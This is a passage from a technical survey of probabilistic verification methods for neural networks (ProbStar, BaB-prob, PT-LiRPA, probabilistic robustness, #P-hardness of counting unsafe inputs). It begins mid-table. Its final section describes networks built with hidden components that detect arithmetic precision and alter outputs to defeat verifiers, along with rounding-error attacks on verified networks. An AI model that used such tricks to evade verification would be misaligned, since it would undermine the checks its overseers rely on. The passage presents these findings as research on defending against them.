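| 2-2 | 0.068 (241 s) | 0.088 (430 s) | 0.077 (48 s) |
| 2-9 | 0.046 (249 s) | 0.120 (747 s) | 0.078 (51 s) |
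| 3-1 | 0.049 (190 s) | 0.056 (274 s) | 0.071 (44 s) |
| 3-6 | 0.067 (360 s) | 0.100 (577 s) | 0.094 (52 s) |
| 3-7 | 0.076 (386 s) | 0.086 (465 s) | 0.136 (44 s) |
| 4-1 | 0.038 (155 s) | 0.084 (347 s) | 0.054 (41 s) |
| 4-7 | 0.066 (382 s) | 0.101 (436 s) | 0.093 (44 s) |
| 5-3 | 0.027 (81 s) | 0.046 (145 s) | 0.039 (40 s) |

Hulls give the narrowest bounds on all nine networks. The gain over ProbStar is largest on network 1-6, but Li and colleagues also chose the best of 250 combinations of settings on that network, so the result there may overstate the method's advantage. The hull runs used a graphics card, while ProbStar runs only on ordinary processor cores. The hulls take up to nine times as long as the zonotopic list, which used a single core.

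The same table reports that basic branch and bound timed out after two hours on every network. It gives no bounds for these runs, although a run that times out still has valid bounds. This version also halves the longest edge instead of using the cutting rule that Boetius and colleagues found to work best. A second experiment, on nine networks with the smooth activation function tanh, does report bounds for basic branch and bound. The hull method finished within 23 minutes on all nine, with widths between 0.014 and 0.078. Basic branch and bound was still running after 30 minutes on seven of them, and its widths ranged from 0.016 to 0.23.

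On the rocket lander, which has nine inputs, the limit per box was 0.001 and the bounds were between 0.08 and 0.65 wide. ProbStar's bounds were between 0.36 and 0.83 wide with the same limit. All of these are loose compared with the zonotopic list's, which were 0.034 wide or less on the same four problems. With a limit of 0.001 per box, a leftover mass of 0.65 means that at least 650 boxes were still undecided when the run stopped. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the number of boxes still grows exponentially with the number of inputs in the worst case.

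### ProbStar: cutting at the ReLUs

A ReLU network is affine on each region where no neuron changes sign. Splitting the input space along the borders of those regions, instead of along the input axes, eliminates the approximation error. The ProbStar method splits it this way. Tran defines a ProbStar by a centre c, a generator matrix V, linear constraints Cα ≤ d and a Gaussian distribution for α. It contains the points c + Vα for all α that satisfy the constraints. A zonotope is the special case in which the constraints only keep each coefficient between −1 and 1.

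An affine layer changes c and V but not the constraints. At a ReLU whose input can have either sign, the analysis makes two copies of the set. One copy gets the constraint that the neuron's input is at least 0, and its points stay as they are. The other gets the opposite constraint, and the neuron's value becomes 0. Both operations are exact. Since α describes the input, a set's constraints always describe the inputs that lead to it, and its mass is the probability that α satisfies them.

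In the small network, cutting at u and then at v produces the four pieces in the earlier table. Adding the constraint z2 ≥ 2 to each piece gives the exact probability, which is 1/4 for uniform inputs.

The process ends after finitely many cuts, because N ReLUs allow at most 2^N combinations of active and inactive states. Computing each region's probability is the difficult part. The Gaussian probability of a region bounded by slanted constraints has no simple formula, so ProbStar has to compute it numerically.

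Any mass in the sets that the approximate mode drops must count as undecided. With uniform inputs and a threshold of 0.2, the analysis of the small network would drop the two pieces where only one ReLU is on. Each has mass 1/8, so the bounds would widen from exactly 1/4 to [1/4, 1/2]. Even when the threshold is low, many small sets can add up to a large undecided mass.

### BaB-prob: cutting only some of the neurons

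Following every combination of signs wastes computation if most neurons hardly affect the event. Boetius and colleagues suggested cutting at neurons as a promising next step, but noted that the resulting regions take a lot of computation to integrate over. Later that year, Wang and Tsiotras (2025), in *BaB-prob*, combined cutting at neurons with branch and bound. Their algorithm cuts at one neuron at a time and uses linear bounds for the rest.

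We can follow it on the small network, using the parallelogram from the zonotope analysis. Before any cut, u and v both range over [−3, 3], so each ReLU output lies between half its input and half its input plus 1.5. Adding the two gives

x1 ≤ z2 ≤ x1 + 3.

The event z2 ≥ 2 is certain only if x1 = 2 and possible only if x1 ≥ −1, so its probability lies between 0 and 3/4. A worst-case check of the whole input box would give bounds of 0 and 1. PROVEN, the earlier method based on linear bounds, stops at this stage.

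Next, cut at u. Where u ≥ 0, the first ReLU outputs u itself, and

1.5·x1 − 0.5·x2 ≤ z2 ≤ 1.5·x1 − 0.5·x2 + 1.5.

Where u ≥ 0, the lower expression is at least 2 on a region of mass 1/6, and the upper expression is at least 2 on a region of mass 13/32. Where u < 0, z2 is ReLU(v). Its lower expression never reaches 2, and its upper expression is at least 2 on a region of mass 1/32. Adding the masses from the two parts puts the probability between 1/6 and 7/16. Also splitting both parts at v = 0 makes every expression exact, and the bounds meet at 1/4. Splitting x1 and x2 at fixed values instead can bring the bounds as close to 1/4 as we like, but the column that ends at x1 = 1 always leaves some mass undecided.

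In a deeper network, the sign of a later neuron is not a linear condition on the input, so the algorithm uses the linear bounds on that neuron too. For the lower bound on the probability, it counts only inputs for which the linear bounds prove both the event and all the signs. For the upper bound, it counts every input for which they allow both. Each count is the probability of a region with flat sides.

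The algorithm always splits the part with the largest gap between its bounds next. Wang and Tsiotras offer two rules for choosing which neuron's sign to split on. The simpler rule finishes each layer before starting the next, so every sign it splits on is an exact linear condition. The other rule scores neurons by how much a split should improve the output bound, and skips neurons whose sign is too uncertain under the linear bounds. The layer-by-layer rule did better on most fully connected networks, and the scoring rule did better on convolutional ones.

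Wang and Tsiotras prove that, for any ReLU network, the algorithm stops after finitely many cuts with the right answer. Unlike the proof for input cells, this one does not require the boundary to have probability 0. It assumes exact masses, but the experiments estimate them from 100,000 random samples per region, so the results hold only with statistical confidence, which Wang and Tsiotras set at a target of 99.99%. By their formula, certifying a probability of 0.95 takes an estimated lower bound of 0.953 when there is a single region, and about 0.963 when the mass is spread over many small regions. The algorithm checks the formula repeatedly as it runs, which the formula does not account for, so the true confidence may be somewhat lower.

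### Cutting inputs or cutting neurons

The experiments add Gaussian noise to an input and check whether the network's answer stays the same with probability at least 0.95. The table shows the percentage of problems each method settled within two minutes, on benchmarks from a 2025 verification competition. Input cutting is the algorithm of Boetius and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Inputs | PROVEN (no cuts) | Input cutting | Neuron cutting, by layer | Neuron cutting, by score |
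|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| linearizenn | 4 | 20.0 | 100 | 95.0 | 81.7 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 10.2 | 92.5 | 48.4 | 47.9 |
| cersyve (control tasks) | 2–5 | 0 | 91.7 | 100 | 100 |
| safenlp | 30 | 35.3 | 41.5 | 99.1 | 99.8 |
| collins_rul_cnn | 400–800 | 91.9 | 93.6 | 95.2 | 96.8 |
| relusplitter, digits | 784 | 18.8 | 18.8 | 100 | 96.3 |
| cora | 784–3,072 | 19.4 | 17.2 | 58.9 | 34.4 |
| relusplitter, photographs | 3,072 | 76.7 | 46.7 | 80.0 | 93.3 |
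| cifar100 | 3,072 | 49.0 | 7.0 | 52.0 | 57.0 |

Input cutting does better than neuron cutting on two out of three benchmarks with up to five inputs, but neuron cutting does better on all benchmarks with 30 or more inputs, often by a wide margin.

If a neuron adds up 784 pixels with equal weights, halving the range of one pixel narrows the neuron's range by less than 0.1%. Halving the neuron's range this way requires splitting every pixel, which produces the 2^784 cells of a uniform grid. Splitting on whether the neuron's sum is positive or negative removes the approximation error of its ReLU with a single cut.

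On several image benchmarks, input splitting solves fewer problems than PROVEN, which does not split the input space. Splitting counts only the boxes that lie wholly inside the event, whereas PROVEN measures the region where its linear bound proves the event. Counting the probability mass of that region within each undecided box would narrow the gap, but the region has a slanted side, so the simple formula for the mass of a box no longer applies.

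The comparison is not entirely even. Input cutting gives guaranteed bounds up to rounding, while neuron cutting in these tests relies on sampling. Wang and Tsiotras also ran input cutting on only four or eight cells at a time on a powerful graphics card, although the algorithm can handle much larger batches. Larger batches might change the results for 30 inputs, but they could not make it practical to process 2^784 cells.

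Neuron cutting depends more on the size of the network. On fully connected digit classifiers with 1,024 neurons per layer, the layer-by-layer rule solved all the problems with two hidden layers, 93% with six and 57% with ten. Input cutting solved 40%, 10% and 7%. On the census task with four inputs, the running time of input cutting hardly changed between networks of 10 and 10,000 neurons, though Boetius and colleagues caution that the larger networks' boundaries may be no more complicated than those of the small ones.

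## What bounds on the output distribution guarantee

In the tests above, input cutting gave bounds that are certain apart from rounding, while neuron cutting gave bounds that hold with 99.99% confidence. Papers call both results probabilistic. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) also uses the word for its method, PT-LiRPA, which supports a different kind of claim. The table separates four kinds of claim about a network that may violate a safety rule.

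| Claim | Example | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Certain bound for one input distribution | If the inputs are uniform, a violation has probability at most 0.01. | ApproxLine, zonotopic lists, input cutting, hulls |
| Certain bound for every distribution in a set | The bound of 0.01 holds for every Gaussian input with a mean between 0 and 1. | Lists built from p-boxes, imprecise copulas |
| Bound with statistical confidence | With 99% confidence, a violation has probability at most 0.01. | Sampling, Monniaux's Monte Carlo method, neuron cutting as tested |
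| Worst-case proof with a confidence level | With 99% confidence, no input in the region causes a violation. | PT-LiRPA |

ProbStar doesn't fit neatly into any row, because it estimates the probabilities of its sets numerically without bounding the error. Least-squares estimates have no bound at all.

A guaranteed bound computed for one input distribution often also holds for others. Input cutting and zonotopic lists use the distribution only to find the probability mass of each cell, so their bounds hold for every distribution that gives the cells the same masses.

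### Confidence from random samples

Suppose we draw n independent inputs, run the network on each and count k violations. If a violation has probability p, then k has a binomial distribution:

P(k violations) = (n choose k) · pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

Given k observed violations, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval contains every value of p for which the probability of k or fewer violations and the probability of k or more are both at least 2.5%. With 10 violations in 1,000 samples, the interval runs from 0.0048 to 0.0183.

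If no sample violates the rule, only an upper bound is of interest. A network with violation probability p passes all n tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To conclude with confidence ψ that p is at most p₀, we need (1 − p₀)ⁿ ≤ 1 − ψ, or

n ≥ ln(1 − ψ)/ln(1 − p₀).

For p₀ = 0.001 and ψ = 0.99, this gives 4,603 samples. Monniaux's formula requires 2.3 million samples for a margin of 0.001, because it doesn't account for the count varying less when violations are rare.

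Sampling scales well because the formula does not depend on the size of the network or the number of inputs. But the confidence level describes how often the procedure gives a correct bound, so someone who checks 100 rules at 99% confidence each should expect about one wrong bound.

### PT-LiRPA: a worst-case proof that may be wrong

CROWN belongs to a family of methods called LiRPA (linear relaxation-based perturbation analysis). These methods need a range for each neuron before they can enclose its ReLU between two lines, and an unnecessarily wide range makes the lines looser. PT-LiRPA estimates each range by drawing random inputs from the region and taking the smallest and largest values they produce at the neuron. A sampled range is never wider than the true one but can be narrower, so the resulting bounds can be false.

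In a toy network with two inputs, the exact output range is [−33, 18.9]. Interval arithmetic gives [−56, 32] and CROWN gives [−42, 24.3]. With ranges from 10,000 samples, CROWN gives [−34.4, 24.2].

Marzari and colleagues offer two guarantees. The weaker one states that, with confidence ψ, the bounds hold for at least a fraction R of the inputs in the region. For a single neuron they require ln(1 − ψ)/ln(R) samples, which is again 4,603 for R = 0.999 and ψ = 0.99. That formula is correct for one end of a range. The probability that both ends together enclose at least a fraction R of the values is

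1 − nRⁿ⁻¹ + (n − 1)Rⁿ,

which is only about 94% for 4,603 samples. Reaching 99% takes about 6,600. Even then, one input in a thousand may break the bounds. Running the whole network on 4,603 random inputs and seeing no violation would support much the same conclusion directly.

The stronger guarantee covers every input. It extends the lower end of each sampled range by

(Y₂ − Y₁)/((1 − p)⁻ᵃ − 1),

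where Y₁ and Y₂ are the two smallest values in the sample and a describes how the low values thin out. The upper end gets a similar extension. Extreme value theory, which studies the largest and smallest values in random samples, then implies that the range contains all the neuron's values with probability at least 1 − 2p. For m neurons together, the confidence is at least 1 − 2mp.

This argument assumes that the pattern among the low values continues to the true minimum. Suppose a neuron's value drops sharply on a set of inputs whose total probability is one in a billion. A sample of 350,000 inputs, the size used in the main experiments, has a 0.035% chance of including any input from that set. If it includes none, the sample gives no evidence of the drop, and the extension may be far too small.

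In tests on ten images per network, PT-LiRPA certified perturbations up to 3.62 times as large as those CROWN certified, at a stated confidence of 99%. One of the digit classifiers has at least 1,024 neurons, so 99% confidence on that network requires p to be no more than about 0.000005. In a separate test on the same network, PT-LiRPA's bounds became looser than those of α-CROWN, a refinement of CROWN, once p fell below about 0.005. Yet the paper reports certified perturbations 1.6 times as large as α-CROWN's on this network. These two results seem hard to reconcile at the stated confidence.

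The 99% is the confidence in PT-LiRPA's result, not the share of inputs that are safe. A guaranteed upper bound of 0.01 on the violation probability allows some inputs to fail, whereas PT-LiRPA's result is that none do. If the sample was misleading, however, that result puts no limit on how many fail.

### Probabilistic robustness

A network is robust if small changes to an input do not change the output much. Local robustness requires the same output only for inputs within a distance r of one chosen input. Global robustness requires any two inputs at most r apart to have the same output. No useful classifier can be globally robust on a connected input space, because some inputs at most r apart lie on opposite sides of a decision boundary.

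Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, propose a requirement between the two. Draw x and x′ independently from the input distribution. The network f is probabilistically robust if

P(‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ k‖x − x′‖ given ‖x − x′‖ ≤ r) ≥ 1 − ε.

For all but a fraction ε of nearby input pairs, the outputs must differ by at most k times the distance between the inputs. For a classifier, f is the vector of class probabilities, because the condition makes little sense for labels.

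The algorithm combines abstract interpretation with sampling. It treats two copies of the network as one network that takes a pair of inputs. It then works backwards from the output pairs that violate the condition to find polyhedra that together contain every violating input pair, so any pair outside them is certain to satisfy the condition. The polyhedra also contain pairs that satisfy the condition, so the algorithm samples inside each one to estimate how much of its probability comes from violating pairs.

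Sampling only where violations are possible is a form of importance sampling. In the small network with uniform inputs, z2 ≥ 3.9 has probability 1/80. The linear bound z2 ≤ x1 + 3 shows that the event requires x1 ≥ 0.9, a region with probability 0.275. One in 22 inputs drawn from that region produces the event, compared with one in 80 from the whole input space. Multiplying the observed frequency by 0.275 then estimates the event's probability over the whole space. This method saves more samples when the event is rarer and the analysis is tighter.

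The algorithm answers yes or no by comparing the estimate with ε, and it attaches no confidence level to the answer. Its description also leaves out a necessary division by the probability that two random inputs are close. Suppose that probability is 0.001, and half of the close pairs violate the condition. A random pair is then both close and in violation with probability 0.0005, well below an ε of 0.01. But the definition applies only to close pairs, so the probability to compare with ε is 0.5.

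Mangal, Sarangmath and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Lipschitz Analysis of Neural Networks*, report that the 2019 algorithm was never implemented, and they replace its sampling with bounds that are certain to hold. Their inputs come from a generative model, which feeds a random Gaussian vector through a decoder. For a box of such vectors, their procedure PROLIP encloses the decoder's outputs in a second box and bounds how fast f can change there. If that bound is at most k, every pair drawn from the first box satisfies the condition. Two independent draws both land in a box of probability mass w with probability w².

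Turning this into a proof for the whole distribution requires many boxes, and Mangal and colleagues only sketch the search for them. The search stops when the sum of w² over suitable boxes reaches 1 − ε. For disjoint boxes, that sum cannot exceed the largest w, so reaching 0.9 would require one box that holds at least 90% of the distribution. The researchers acknowledge that this stopping condition is stronger than the property requires.

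The boxes in the PROLIP experiments are far too small to prove probabilistic robustness. The widest extend 0.1 on either side of their center in each of 100 coordinates. A standard Gaussian coordinate lands in such an interval with probability at most 0.08, so each box has probability mass below 10⁻¹⁰⁹. The experiments measured PROLIP's running time on one box and did not prove probabilistic robustness for any network.

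### Inputs that an attacker chooses

Probability bounds do not protect against an attacker who searches for failures, because the attacker does not draw inputs from the assumed distribution. In the small network with uniform inputs, z1 ≤ −2 has probability 0, but anyone who can set x1 = 1.5 and x2 = 1 produces it every time.

Mangal and colleagues intend their definition of probabilistic robustness for settings without an attacker, where a failure on a very unlikely input may be acceptable. It concerns how often failures happen in ordinary use, whereas worst-case robustness requires that no input in a region cause a failure. A proof of worst-case robustness also establishes probabilistic robustness, since the failure probability is then 0 for every distribution on the region. When no such proof exists, a worst-case analysis does not distinguish a network that fails on one image in a billion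 from one that fails on half of them.

Whether a worst-case or a probabilistic guarantee is appropriate depends on where the inputs come from. Spammers adapt to a filter, so its designers need worst-case guarantees wherever they can get them. Sensor noise does not adapt, so a probabilistic guarantee suits it well if the assumed noise distribution is accurate.

### When the input distribution is wrong

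Let Q be the assumed input distribution and P the true one. Suppose they differ by at most δ in total variation, so that no event's probability differs by more than δ. An output event B is also an event about the input, so if an analysis proves that B has probability between l and u under Q, then

l − δ ≤ P(f(X) ∈ B) ≤ u + δ.

Every bound widens by at most δ, whatever the network's depth or weights. The widening is sometimes necessary, because P may have moved a share δ of the probability from harmless inputs to inputs that cause the event.

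The difference can be large. In the small network, z2 ≥ 2 has probability 0.25 for uniform inputs and about 0.067 for truncated Gaussian inputs, although both input distributions have the same range. The two distributions must therefore differ by at least 0.18 in total variation.

Probabilistic robustness is more sensitive because it is a conditional probability. Drawing two inputs can double the difference to 2δ, and dividing by the probability c that the two are close can raise the error to 2δ/c. If c = 0.001, a δ of 0.0005 means the true robustness could be anywhere from 0 to 1. This undermines the 2019 paper's suggestion that a proof for a standard distribution is still informative when the true distribution is unknown.

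### Rare events

For rare events, even a small δ can exceed the computed bound. If an analysis proves that a failure has probability at most 0.000001 and δ is 0.01, the failure probability under the true distribution is only guaranteed to be at most 0.010001.

Data alone cannot make δ small enough to support claims about one-in-a-million failures. If engineers fit a distribution to 10,000 recorded aircraft encounters, a type of encounter with probability 1/10,000 has a 37% chance of never appearing in the record. Claims about much rarer failures therefore depend on the shape the engineers assume for the distribution where they have no observations.

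A stronger assumption avoids this problem. If no event is more than twice as likely under P as under Q, a bound of one in a million under Q becomes two in a million under P. But an engineer has to justify the factor of two for unlikely inputs too, where evidence is scarcest.

Undecided mass has a similar effect even when the distribution is correct, because an upper probability can never be smaller than the undecided mass. On ACAS Xu network 1-6, the hull method's bounds were 0.015 wide, while ProbStar's estimates of the probability were at most about 0.00002. Narrowing the bounds to 0.000001 would require dividing the undecided mass by 15,000. If each halving takes 16 times as many cells, this would take about 5 × 10¹⁶ times as many cells. The growth may be slower in practice, because the boundary of a rare event often runs through unlikely inputs, where cells have little mass.

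Plain sampling needs about 4.6 million tests without a failure to show, with 99% confidence, that the failure probability is below one in a million. That is feasible for a small network, but a bound of one in a billion would take about 4.6 billion tests.

### Counting unsafe inputs is #P-complete

Finding out whether a network has any unsafe input is NP-complete. The corresponding counting problem is to find how many inputs are unsafe, out of the finitely many that a computer can represent. If the inputs are uniformly distributed, dividing this count by the total gives the exact failure probability.

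*The #DNN-Verification Problem* proves that counting a network's unsafe inputs is #P-complete, which makes it as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. The proof uses a known translation of formulas into networks in which each solution corresponds to exactly one unsafe input, so counting the unsafe inputs also counts the solutions. A fast exact method for all networks would therefore also solve every problem in NP quickly, because the count shows whether a formula has any solutions.

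This result rules out a method that is always fast and always exact, unless P = NP. Particular networks can still be easy, like the small network with four linear pieces. Sampling can still give approximate answers, but it is hard to remove the remaining error or to tell a very small probability from zero.

The paper's exact algorithm is a form of input cutting. It checks each cell with a standard verifier and keeps cutting until no cell is undecided. On networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 neurons, the algorithm took between 196 and 234 minutes. With five inputs, it did not finish within 24 hours.

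The same paper offers a randomized alternative, CountingProVe. It splits the region so that both halves contain roughly equal numbers of unsafe samples, keeps one at random, and repeats until an exact count is quick. After s splits, each unsafe input remains with probability 2⁻ˢ, so multiplying the count by 2ˢ gives the true count on average. CountingProVe then lowers this estimate slightly by multiplying it by 2⁻ᵝ. By Markov's inequality, the result exceeds the true count with probability at most 2⁻ᵝ.

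With β = 0.02, a single run is almost worthless as a lower bound. The smallest result of 350 runs is too high only if all 350 results are, which has probability at most 2⁻⁷, or about 0.8%. Counting safe inputs in the same way gives the upper bound. The paper states 99% confidence for the interval, but either bound can be wrong, so the argument supports about 98.4% confidence that both hold.

For property 2 on ACAS Xu network 2-7, CountingProVe bounded the share of unsafe inputs between 2.35% and 5.22% after four hours. Plain sampling would give an interval of the same width, with the same kind of guarantee, from about 1,200 random inputs.

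Exact answers are also difficult to get because cutting at neurons produces regions with slanted sides. Mangal and colleagues note that the Gaussian mass of general convex shapes is hard to compute without randomized methods.

### Rounding errors

Most of the proofs above concern a network that computes with real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits and round after each operation. Rounding can affect both the verifier and the network it checks.

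Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, built images that disprove a verifier's claims. They darkened an image until the verifier MIPVerify could only just certify it as robust. They then took the permitted change that came closest to altering the classification and added random adjustments of about 0.0000002 per pixel. Accumulated rounding errors in the running network sometimes changed its classification. The errors differed between five implementations of the same convolution, so each implementation needed its own search.

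Rounding every bound outwards accounts for rounding errors in the verifier's calculation, but *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows that the resulting bounds may not hold for the deployed network. In double precision with downward rounding, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0 when computed from left to right, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Parallel hardware may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next. Even if a verifier uses exact arithmetic and proves the right result for the real-valued network, the deployed network may behave differently.

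For an ordinary network, a safety margin can account for the difference between the deployed and exact outputs. Suppose the two never differ by more than τ, and the event is that the output is at least t. If the analysis counts a cell as inside the event only when its lowest output is at least t + τ, and as outside only when its highest output is below t − τ, the resulting bounds also hold for the deployed network.

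The margin widens the bounds by the full probability of any atom at the threshold. In the small network, z2 is exactly 0 with probability 3/8. If a later layer adds 0.1 and 0.2 and then subtracts 0.3, double precision can turn that 0 into about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷, so the event "output greater than 0" has probability 1 instead of 5/8. With the margin, the whole 3/8 counts as undecided.

The total variation argument cannot replace the margin. A computer can represent only finitely many inputs, and the total variation distance between any distribution on a finite set and a continuous one is 1, the maximum.

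The margin also has to be based on the hardware and software that actually run the network. Szász and colleagues built networks with hidden components that detect the precision or order of the operations and change the output by an arbitrary amount. None of the verifiers they tested bounded these networks' outputs correctly. Anyone who verifies a network from an untrusted supplier therefore has to fix the order and precision of its operations, or use arithmetic whose rounding errors have a known bound. Szász and colleagues suggest fixed-point arithmetic, and Jia and Rinard recommend quantized networks, which avoid floating-point numbers.
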